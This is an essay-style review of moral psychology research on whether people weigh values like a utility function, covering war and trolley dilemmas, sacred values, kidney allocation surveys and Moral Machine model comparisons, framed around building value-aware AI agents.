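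A designer could get the same behaviour from a permanent function by including willingness as a feature, just as "taking the last apple" can count as a separate option for Sen's dinner guest. We can't tell from the data whether people build a function afresh or use a stored one with enough features. Both are almost equally demanding for the designer, because someone has to know which circumstances change the weights. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that fairness, reciprocity, entitlement, merit and honesty could all change them in other dilemmas. A single weight for "sparing civilians" would not account for any of these circumstances.

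### Weighing without deliberating

Economists usually claim only that people behave as if they maximize a utility function, but Guzmán and colleagues argue that rightness functions actually exist, briefly, in people's minds. They propose a mental system in which one part sets the weights on moral values, another works out which options are available, and a third finds the option with the highest rightness. The system works unconsciously, much as vision does, and the person is aware only of a feeling that one option is right. Arguments and reflection can still change the weights by changing how someone sees the situation.

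If they are right, people weigh their values without deliberating about them. This would support the process reading but be evidence against value-based deliberation. An agent that explained its advice by listing weights would then be describing something its user had never consciously done.

Guzmán and colleagues argue against deliberation on the grounds that consistency would be too hard to achieve consciously. The 21 versions contain 29 different outcomes, so participants would have to keep track of 435 possible comparisons. They took about 15 minutes to answer 42 questions, or about 20 seconds each, and the instructions asked what they *felt* was right. The researchers also claim that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that respect GARP.

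That last claim is wrong. A person who always picks the middle option (or, if there are two, the one that spares more civilians) never violates GARP in any of the 21 versions and doesn't need to remember earlier answers. When the options lie on a straight line, the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved is highest at the halfway point, so this person chooses as though maximizing that product. The researchers' rounding to whole millions disturbs this slightly, but a consistent ranking of the outcomes still fits all 21 choices.

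Most participants can't have followed exactly this rule, because they would have compromised whenever they could, whereas people who compromised did so 58 per cent of the time. The rule also takes no account of whether anyone volunteered. But a slightly richer rule, such as starting from the middle and bombing less if the soldiers are volunteers, might come close to what some participants did. The experiment is strong evidence that a utility function can represent many people's judgements in this dilemma, but weaker evidence that their minds compute one.

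The time people take to choose provides some support for quick, unconscious weighing. In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024) had 75 UK students make 160 rapid choices, such as whether it is worse to be cruel or selfish. The average choice took about two and a half seconds. The researchers analysed the timings with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers evidence for both options until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. The balance shifts more slowly when the options are closely matched, so those choices should take longer. The students did take slightly longer to choose between values that were similarly important to them.

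In two further studies, neither a distracting mental task nor alcohol changed how these choices related to the values people reported in a questionnaire, which suggests that the choices don't depend much on deliberation. However, the choices involved no quantities, so people could have made them by consulting a ranking, and neighbouring positions in a ranking may also take longer to compare. In the first study, the order of importance implied by the choices agreed only moderately with the order in the questionnaire (average rank correlation 0.5).

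### Greene's dual-process model

The psychologist Joshua Greene's rival explanation of moral dilemmas began with two stories about a runaway trolley. In the first, a bystander can save five workers by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards one other worker. In the second, the bystander has to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people accept the first and reject the second.

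*Moral judgment as information processing* summarizes Greene's explanation that intuitive emotional responses mainly drive *deontological* judgments, which concern rights and duties. In his account, controlled reasoning supports *utilitarian* judgments, which aim at the greatest overall good. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, points out that these are separate claims. Evidence that emotion makes people refuse to push the man doesn't show that the people who would push him reached that judgment by reasoning.

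Greene originally assumed in his model that the emotional response was faster than the rational one. The time-pressure experiments of Tinghög and colleagues are evidence against this, and Greene has since dropped the assumption but kept the distinction between more emotional and more rational responses.

Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the thought of harming an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm that no other consideration can outweigh, whereas people can trade other emotions off against competing considerations. If so, no compromise should feel right to anyone, and a designer would have to represent the ban on harm as a constraint instead of giving it a weight. Cushman and Greene called the idea speculative and asked for a test. Guzmán and colleagues designed the war dilemma partly to provide one, and the large number of compromises is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

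Greene objected in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023) that the dual-process theory allows for compromise. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he argued that the model can respond to incentives. He also cited a 2014 paper he wrote with Amitai Shenhav, in which people combine their emotional aversion to an act with its benefits to reach an overall judgement.

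Cosmides and colleagues reply that this misses their main point, that the compromises were consistent. The experiments in the 2014 paper covered only all-or-nothing judgements. The paper doesn't specify how many civilians should die or describe a mechanism that would keep a long series of compromises consistent. They conclude that no version of the dual-process model can explain the results.

They are right that Greene's model makes no definite prediction about the war dilemma. But the middle-option rule shows that a mechanism can produce consistent compromises without optimizing, so a dual-process model with a simple rule for settling conflicts might also produce them. The two sides also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Once Greene accepts that people combine aversion and benefit in one overall judgement, both sides think the mind integrates competing considerations, and they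 disagree mainly about how it does so.

### Values that people refuse to trade

The war dilemma trades lives against lives, and people may react differently when the trade is for money. In *Protected Values*, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) studied values that people say they would never trade for anything, especially economic gain. They found that people who hold such values tend to treat a small violation as no better than a large one, and to get angry when someone suggests a trade. These people may also deny that any trade-off is necessary. Someone who thinks that destroying one species is just as bad as destroying ten doesn't fit a linear model, in which harm grows with quantity.

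Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of a sacred value for money a *taboo trade-off*, and a conflict between two sacred values a *tragic trade-off*. In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a transplant that would save a boy's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. They thought less of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between two children who both needed a transplant, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

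The taboo is therefore partly against making trade-offs openly, and people may make more of them than they admit. Hospitals, for example, have budgets, and someone has to decide what to buy. People who hold this taboo might object to an agent that displays the price it puts on a life, even if they would accept all its decisions. The results of Guzmán and colleagues may also be typical only of tragic trade-offs, in which people expect to have to give something up.

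In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) used brain imaging to test whether sacred values are just values with a very high price. In the scanner, thirty-two people read statements ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", then chose between each statement and its opposite. Afterwards, they could sell any answer by agreeing to sign a document that contradicted it.

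To sell an answer, participants named a price between $1 and $100 and then rolled dice. If the dice showed more than their price, they sold the answer for the amount on the dice. Asking for more than the least they would accept could therefore only lose them a sale they wanted. They could also refuse to sell an answer at any price, and Berns and colleagues classed those answers as sacred.

Berns and colleagues found that when people read statements they later refused to sell, activity was higher in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies connect with moral judgement, and in a prefrontal area connected with retrieving rules. Statements they were willing to sell produced more activity in parietal areas connected with costs and benefits. If these sacred values simply had very high utility, the brain regions that track utility should have responded to them most strongly, but they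 did not. In a later survey, participants said they had based 73 per cent of their sacred answers and 28 per cent of the others on right and wrong.

The imaging evidence for rules is suggestive but weak. The scans were taken while participants were only reading, so they provide little evidence about how people choose between two values. Each brain area also takes part in many tasks, so activity in an area that helps retrieve rules doesn't prove that a person was retrieving a rule.

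The auction is an even less convincing test of whether a value has a price. Participants received the average of their 62 answers, so selling one more answer, even for $100, would have added only about $1.60 to their pay. Many people would turn down $1.60 to avoid signing something they found repugnant, but might still accept a million dollars. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because few people asked for prices near $100. But that doesn't show what the people who refused to name a price would have done for a much larger sum.

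*Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019) reports an experiment in which supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Their ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. When rating sacred values, they also answered faster (4.7 seconds versus 5.5) and had less activity in prefrontal and parietal areas that other research links to deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits.

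This pattern fits people who look up a rule instead of weighing the two sides, but weighing would also fit the faster answers. In a drift-diffusion model, people decide quickly when one side is much stronger than the other, which is presumably the case for someone prepared to die for a cause. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* also warns that the researchers selected these participants for their extreme views. Most users of a value-aware agent would be less committed.

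### When absolute values give way

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner report experiments in which many people who rejected all trade-offs involving a value they called absolute would accept one if the probability or amount of harm to that value was small enough compared with the benefit.

This is hard to reconcile with infinite weights, which would rule out even the tiniest risk, as in Schroeder's example of a ban on lying. A large but finite weight fits better. Suppose that destroying a forest is worth −10,000 to someone and a new hospital is worth 10. They will refuse to trade the forest for one hospital or even a hundred, but they will accept a hospital that carries less than a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying the forest.

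The person may instead have a rule against harming forests and treat very small risks as no risk at all. A designer could distinguish these explanations by changing the benefit. Two hospitals would justify twice the risk if the person gives forests a finite weight, but under the rule the largest acceptable risk would stay the same however many hospitals were offered.

People may also not know how absolute their values are until they face a hard case. An agent that takes a statement like "I would never risk that" literally may refuse options the user would accept on reflection, but one that treats every such statement as negotiable may violate values the user won't trade.

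### Whether the brain uses a common scale

Trade-offs between very different goods would be easier to explain if the brain converted them into one kind of value. Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, looked for evidence of this in moral decisions where the outcomes varied in size and probability. For example, a rescuer might have to choose between saving one person for certain and a 20 per cent chance of saving ten, which would save two on average.

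Shenhav and Greene found that people weighing moral trade-offs use many of the same brain areas as they do for ordinary choices. Earlier research had linked separate brain structures to the probability of an outcome, its magnitude, and the combination of the two into a decision (Harvard Gazette, 2010). Their results suggest that at least some moral decisions rely on these general decision-making systems and don't require a special moral faculty.

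The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the brain area most often credited with combining values, but researchers disagree about what it does. Shenhav and Greene later proposed that it weighs emotional responses against the benefits of an action. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) suggests that it helps to regulate emotion. If so, the area could make someone more likely to push a man off a bridge by calming their horror at the act, without calculating any values.

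Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) question whether the brain uses a common scale at all in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*. Brain activity often rises and falls with the value of an option, but it may reflect something else that varies with value, such as how much attention the option attracts. Hayden and Niv also point out that people could make many choices using simple heuristics that never assign an overall value to anything, or could learn directly which action to take in a situation without storing how good each option is. De Font-Reaulx's description of the neuroscience as overwhelming support for a common currency therefore looks too strong.

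Unfamiliar comparisons could help settle the question. Suppose someone has learned from experience to help a neighbour before finishing their own work, and to visit a sick friend before going to a party. If their brain values all four on one scale, they should be able to choose between the neighbour and the friend fairly easily the first time both need help. If they have learned only what to do in each situation, they will need another way to decide. The participants in the war dilemma presumably had no experience of choosing how many civilians to bomb, so they can't have learned their answers directly. They might have relied on a common scale or a simple rule for splitting the difference.

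## Interviews and repeated questions about who should get a kidney

Researchers can also ask people whether they weigh their values or follow a simple rule, and several studies have done so using the same task. Participants read short descriptions of two patients who need a kidney and choose which of them should get the only one available. The descriptions list a few features, such as the years of life a transplant would add or the number of people who depend on the patient. Kidneys are in short supply. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States need a transplant, and algorithms already help match patients with donors. Some researchers want these algorithms to reflect the public's moral views, which they try to learn from such surveys. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) puts similar dilemmas to language models.

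### Twenty people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was making rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count and then talked through three choices. The researchers tailored one choice to each person's stated concerns. The other two, described below, were the same for everyone, and people in an earlier study had often answered them differently on different days.

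| | Case 1: patient A | Case 1: patient B | Case 2: patient A | Case 2: patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |

Fourteen of the 20 chose patient A in Case 1, and 12 chose patient A in Case 2.

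People who relied on the same feature often did so because of different values. Some gave weight to years on the waiting list because a long wait suggested an urgent need. Others did so because the patient had already suffered through that time on dialysis, or because they felt it was fair to serve people in turn. An agent that treated waiting time as a measure of fairness would misrepresent the values of anyone who used it to judge urgency. One participant valued waiting time but said that a patient who had just joined the list with a year to live should come before someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

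### The rules people described

Half of the participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other non-linear way. Three of them considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. One explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. To them, patient A's extra dependent makes no difference in Case 1, where both patients have at least one, but counts fully in Case 2. A linear model gives it the same weight in both cases. Others cared about waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

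A designer can build thresholds like these into a utility function by scoring dependents as 0 or 1 before adding. It is harder to accommodate people who ignore small *differences*, as seven participants did. One of them decided that the two-year gap in waiting time in Case 1 was too small to matter. Another participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and this person has to compare three patients:

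| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 10 | 2 |
| Yusuf | 15 | 1 |
| Zoe | 20 | 0 |

Xavier is chosen over Yusuf, and Yusuf over Zoe, because in both comparisons the years they would gain are close, so dependents decide. But Zoe is chosen over Xavier because she would gain ten more years. These preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them. Each person made only three comparisons in the interviews, which is too few to show how often people who describe such a rule would actually have circular preferences.

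Eight participants decided difficult cases by one prominent feature. In Case 2, one of them chose patient B based on years of life. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose patient A, who had waited longer. These participants had usually considered several features first, so deciding by one may have been only the last step of a longer process.

Four participants counted points for each patient. In Case 1, one of them gave patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and patient B two, for work hours and waiting time, but said that dependents and years of life should count for more. Counting points is the closest method in the interviews to a linear model, although in a plain count, an advantage of one year of life earns one point, the same as an advantage of twenty years.

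The weight some participants gave to one feature depended on other features. Two said that a patient's children should count only if they were young, which a utility function can represent if it includes the children's ages. Another said that waiting time mattered more when the two patients were similar in other ways. This is a bigger problem for a utility function because the weights depend on who the other patient is, as with Sen's dinner guest.

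Simple versions of these rules give different answers to the two cases:

| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the patient who gains more years | A | B |
| Choose the patient who has waited longer | B | A |
| Prefer any dependents to none, then more years | A | A |
| Give one point per favourable feature | A, by 3 to 2 | Tie, 2 to 2 |

In the last row, neither patient's weight in Case 2 counts as an advantage. A linear model with suitable coefficients can reproduce every row, so we couldn't identify anyone's rule from the two answers alone. The interviews add information that a survey lacks, if people describe their methods accurately. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) has since built rules like these into models of people's choices.

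Not everyone had a settled method. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that work hours shouldn't matter, then used them in Case 1 as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty, and some of these said more information about the patients might change their decision. Someone who imagines the missing details differently on different days could give different answers without any change in their values.

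### What people said about weighing

After the three choices, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how a person might decide:

- going with their gut
- choosing the option they would regret least
- choosing the option that gives most satisfaction or pride
- stringing together if-then statements about cutoffs
- giving each feature a priority weight, then adding or comparing the weights

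Most participants picked priority weights as the best match, and some said they had been trying to use them. If-then statements were the second most common choice. But when the interviewer asked about the weights, participants could say only that one feature mattered more than another.

This counts in favour of the process reading, and even of value-based deliberation, at least when an interviewer is asking for reasons. But the list didn't include deciding on one prominent feature or counting points, so people who did either may have picked weighing as the nearest match. Participants also tended to confuse how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, understandably, since they were supposed to be on a policy-making committee. Keswani and colleagues concluded that the five descriptions weren't very useful and that people's reasons for particular choices revealed more.

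### How far to trust the explanations

Some of those reasons may also be wrong. The participant who gave more weight to waiting time in Case 2 said that the patients there were closer in dependents and in years of life than in Case 1. But the patients differed by one dependent in both cases, and by ten years of life in Case 2 compared with five in Case 1. The participant may have misremembered Case 1, or may have felt that waiting time mattered more and then looked for a reason.

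People can even defend moral answers they never gave, an effect called *choice blindness*. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper form. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing opposite versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

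Each participant discussed two reversed statements, and 69 per cent failed to notice at least one of them. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read what participants had said in support of their ratings. By the raters' unanimous judgement, 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes that stage magicians exploit a similar weakness when they force an option on a spectator who believes the choice was free.

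The effect seems to be stronger for less familiar choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers, as workers do when helping to train language models. On some trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked for a justification. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate". Other justifications still fitted the original choice, so some people apparently kept track of their real reasons without noticing the swap.

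These experiments show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how someone decided, but they don't show that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested the accuracy of people's explanations more directly. In three studies, people made 100 choices between rental homes or films that varied on nine features. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature and which of three common shortcuts, if any, they had used. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and methods that best fitted the choices.

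People knew their weights surprisingly well. The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other people who saw all the choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participants did, so participants were probably not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

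Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it completely correctly, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance. A full weighted sum best described only 40 per cent of participants, and the rest seemed to use shortcuts.

Someone in the kidney interviews who couldn't name an exact weight may still have used one, since Morris and colleagues got good answers by asking for ratings on a 100-point scale. People who say "I weigh the features" are describing their method, which participants in that study got wrong more often than their weights. Choosing a home is also easier to observe in oneself than choosing who gets a kidney. Morris and colleagues' participants had a hundred choices to learn from, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

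### The same questions ten times

People who apply a fixed set of weights without error should give the same answer whenever they face the same two patients. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in two studies by asking people 60 kidney questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, disguised by changes to the order of the features and the positions of the patients. In Study 2, which included Cases 1 and 2 above, each of the six appeared twice per session.

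The researchers recruited 30 people for Study 1 and 82 for Study 2 but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. People who keep up with ten sessions are probably more careful than average, so answers could be less stable in the general public.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of repetitions in which a person chose the patient they picked more often overall. Someone who chose patient A in 16 of 20 repetitions would be 80 per cent stable, and nobody could score below 50 per cent. In cases where almost everyone agreed, average stability was about 99 per cent. In controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, according to the paper's summary. For the four cases that really divided participants, the average departure rates in the paper's tables are between 10 and 14 per cent. Stability varied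 widely between people, from 50 to 100 per cent in the controversial cases of Study 2. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six repeated questions.

Accidental clicks don't seem to be the main cause of the changed answers. In Study 2, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. People also didn't seem to be rushing. In Case 2, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either. In one easy case, the patients differed on all five features, as they do in Cases 1 and 2, and people were still 99 per cent stable.

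The best predictor of whether someone's answers were stable was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear model to each person's answers and found that people were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores). They interpret a small gap as a sign that the case felt difficult. But part of this correlation comes from the method, because the model was fitted to the same repeated answers. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the model will tend to give those patients similar scores, whatever the reason for switching. People also answered these cases more slowly, which is better evidence that the cases felt hard.

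### Did people change their method?

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people decided the same way from one session to the next. They trained a separate model on each session and used it to predict the answer to every possible question. The table shows how often two models' predictions matched.

| Models compared | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
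| Different people, all sessions | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

The simulated person followed a lexical ordering without error. Models of this person still sometimes differed, because 60 questions are too few to learn the rule exactly. Models of real people differed more, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions across sessions.

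The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the simulated person never made a mistake. Someone with fixed weights who made occasional mistakes would also produce sessions that differed from one another. A fairer baseline would add random errors at the rate seen in the repeated questions.

The models of different people in the table were each trained on up to ten sessions, while the models of the same person were each trained on only one. With so little data, two models of the same person will disagree fairly often even if the person hasn't changed. So the table also doesn't establish that people agree with themselves hardly more than they agree with strangers.

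### When people can flip a coin

Most of these surveys force people to choose a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people the option of flipping a coin, while another 60 had to choose. Both groups answered the same 15 questions. The table shows the total votes for the patients most people preferred and for their rivals.

| Group | Preferred patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
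|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

People who could flip a coin did so 30 per cent of the time. If they flipped only when they saw the patients as exactly equal, dividing the flips evenly between the patients should reproduce the choices of the group that had to choose. An even split gives the preferred patients 77 per cent of the votes, but they got 83 per cent when people had to choose. Ignoring the flips gives them 89 per cent, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who flipped a coin would have chosen the preferred patient about 71 per cent of the time if they'd had to choose.

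McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Of the 60 people who had to choose between them, 54 picked the lighter drinker, but 35 of the 62 people who were allowed to flip a coin did so. People can evidently see which patient has the slight advantage but don't think it should decide who gets the kidney.

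In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision. All of them assume that people score patients with a linear utility function, but they differ on when people flip a coin. In the simplest, people tend to flip when the scores are close:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{u(A)-u(B)} + e^{u(B)-u(A)}}$$

λ represents how willing the person is to leave the decision to chance. If λ is 1, the person flips a coin about 58 per cent of the time when the patients score equally and about 27 per cent of the time when their scores differ by 2.

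The researchers fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on another 20, for 106 people who had used the coin at least once and 132 who had to choose. In the table, "best for" is the share of people whose answers the model predicted best. "Probability" is the chance the model typically gave to a person's actual answer, converted from the researchers' measure of fit.

| When the person would flip | Coin allowed: best for | Coin allowed: probability | Forced choice: best for | Forced choice: probability |
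|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are close | 27% | 43% | 20% | 63% |
| Scores are far apart | 10% | 41% | 23% | 63% |
| Both scores are low | 8% | 41% | 1% | 57% |
| Both scores are high | 21% | 44% | 1% | 58% |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0% | 39% | 2% | 56% |
| Standard logistic model | 5% | 41% | 3% | 58% |
| Neural network | 28% | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Random answers | 1% | 33% | 5% | 50% |

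No single explanation fits everyone. Some people seem to flip the coin when the patients are nearly equal, and others when both patients have a strong claim. The model closest to incomparability, in which people flip unless one patient is better on every feature, was not the best fit for anyone who could use the coin.

The improvements are also modest. When people could choose to flip a coin, the best indecision models typically gave the actual answer a probability of 43 or 44 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the standard model. With only 20 answers to learn from, a model may sometimes have come out best by chance, which could explain why some people seemed to flip when one patient was clearly better. The neural network predicted some people very well, but when the coin was allowed it typically did slightly worse than random guessing, probably because it had fitted chance patterns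 in so little data.

In some models, people hesitate when the options' scores are close, and in others they hesitate when the scores are far apart. Both kinds of model did equally well when people had to choose, so forced choices can't show an agent when its user would have preferred not to decide.

### Noise, a new method or a tie

In a random utility model, a person will choose patient A about 86 per cent of the time if A's score is 1.8 higher than patient B's, which matches the average stability in Cases 1 and 2. A lead of 4.6 gives 99 per cent, the figure for the easy cases. The model also predicts that answers will change most often when scores are close. A defender of utility models can therefore accept all of Boerstler and colleagues' findings about changing answers and attribute the changes to noise.

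The reply is reasonable, but apparent noise can also come from a rule, as with the driver who takes the highway whenever it rains. The two explanations differ in when they predict answers will change. Suppose someone chooses patient A in Case 1 86 per cent of the time, and each answer is an independent draw. Any two of their answers will differ about 24 per cent of the time, whether given on the same day or different days. If this person instead uses another rule on 14 per cent of days, answers from different days will still differ about 24 per cent of the time, but answers from the same day will always agree. Study 2 asked each repeated question twice per session, so its data could help distinguish these explanations, although the stability measure combines all the answers. People might also remember their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent within a session than they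 are.

A change of method should also affect several answers at once. If someone who usually goes by years of life chooses patient A in Case 1 and patient B in Case 2, both answers should reverse on a day when they go by waiting time. Independent noise would rarely reverse both on the same day. If a person is still forming an opinion, as some interviewees seemed to be, their answers should instead change early in the two weeks and then settle.

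A researcher could find out whether two patients are really tied by offering a coin flip and then using the small-improvement test, which gives one patient an extra year of life. Someone who had judged the patients exactly equal should now choose that patient. Someone who ignores small differences, or finds the patients incomparable, would probably still want to flip the coin.

How an agent should respond depends on why a person's answers change. If the changes are noise, asking more often and averaging the answers gives a better estimate of the person's weights. If the person alternates between two rules, the average is a compromise they may never have used, and it would be better to ask which rule they endorse. If the person sees a tie, a coin toss might suit them, but as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients still care about the result. An agent trained only on forced choices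 might always give the kidney to a patient who has three drinks a week over one who has four, a difference that most people would ignore.

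## How well utility models predict human moral choices

A researcher can count how many of people's answers a utility model gets wrong, whatever makes those answers vary. To estimate how many of those missed answers could have been predicted, the most useful studies fit several models to the same choices and compare them.

### Fifteen million decisions about driverless cars

The largest comparison uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions from people in over 200 countries. In each dilemma, a driverless car is about to kill one of two groups, and the participant decides whether it should stay on course or swerve. The groups contain 20 types of character, including girls, old men, female doctors, criminals and dogs. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) fitted models to the 15.2 million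 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

Their *utilitarian* model gives each type of character a utility and adds up the utilities on each side:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i l_i$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type *i* on that side and $u_i$ is their utility. The name is a loose one, since a strict utilitarian would count all people equally, but in this model a doctor can count for more than a criminal. The *deontological* model takes no account of who is on each side and adds up principles instead:

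$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

$f_m$ is 1 if principle *m* applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_m$ is the strength of the principle. Agrawal and colleagues started with two principles. A side loses points if the car would have to swerve to save it, and it loses points if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The *hybrid* model adds the two sums together:

$$v_{\text{hybrid}} = v_{\text{utilitarian}} + v_{\text{deontological}}$$

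In all three models, the logistic formula turns the difference between the two sides' scores into a probability. This makes even the deontological model a utility model. It treats a rule as a penalty, and in the hybrid model enough lives on the other side can outweigh that penalty.

Agrawal and colleagues compared these models with two benchmarks. The first was a neural network that received a full description of each dilemma as 42 numbers and could combine them in any way that improved its predictions. It had over 3,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 22 in the hybrid model. The second was a lookup table that predicted the choice most participants had made in each dilemma. The table below gives each model's accuracy and its predictive loss as a share of the choices each benchmark predicts correctly.

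| Model | Accuracy | Loss against the network | Loss against the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Hybrid with six more principles | 76.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| Final model | 76.8% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Neural network | 76.8% | – | 4.5% |
| Lookup table | 80.4% | – | – |

The hybrid model missed between 1.6 and 6 per cent of the predictable choices. The lower figure is probably too low, since a better network might find patterns that this one missed. Agrawal and colleagues tested the lookup table on the same answers they had used to build it, so it automatically got the answer right for any dilemma that only one person had answered. This probably makes the higher figure too high.

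"Predictable" here means predictable from the dilemma alone, because the models have no information about who is answering. Suppose half of all participants always save the younger person and the other half always save whoever is crossing legally. Participants would then split evenly between a young jaywalker and an old person with a green light, and a model could predict their answers no better than chance, although each participant is perfectly predictable. An agent that learned one user's weights might do much better than 77 per cent.

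### Why a neural network is a useful benchmark

A designer who wants to know what a model lacks would naturally look at the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from what people chose. In a very large dataset, this mostly turns up flukes. Let *f*(*x*) be the share of all people who would save the left-hand group in dilemma *x*, and *g*(*x*) the model's prediction. The observed share is *y* = *f*(*x*) + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². On average, the squared gap between data and model is

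$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

The second term is noise that no model could predict. If the true share is 30 per cent and only ten people answer, the observed share will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. With enough dilemmas, the largest gaps will be mostly due to this noise.

The network learns from many similar dilemmas at once, so its prediction $\hat{f}$ averages out much of this noise. If the designer compares the model with the network instead of the data, the squared gap becomes

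$$E[(\hat{f}-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + 2E[(f-g)(\hat{f}-f)] + E[(\hat{f}-f)^2]$$

The last two terms depend on the network's errors, which shrink as the dataset grows, while σ² stays the same. Once these two terms add up to less than σ², the network is a better guide to the model's mistakes than the data are. Nobody can check this directly, because *f* is unknown. The network predicted worse than the simpler models on small samples, and Agrawal and colleagues took the point at which it began to predict better as a sign that they had enough data.

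The hybrid model differed most from the data on a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Apparently, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants chose to kill the people, compared with only 11 to 26 per cent in 44 very similar dilemmas. The hybrid model predicted 12 per cent and the network 17 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but 649 independent answers can't come out like that by chance. A recording fault or one person answering hundreds of times seems more likely. In either case, changing the model to fit this dilemma would have made it worse.

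### What the hybrid model lacked

The predictions of the hybrid model and the network differed most for dilemmas in which the car could stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of these, 25 per cent of 2,541 participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 24 per cent and the hybrid model 66 per cent. The hybrid model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in utility between the person and the animal. Most participants seem to have put people before animals regardless of which was crossing legally.

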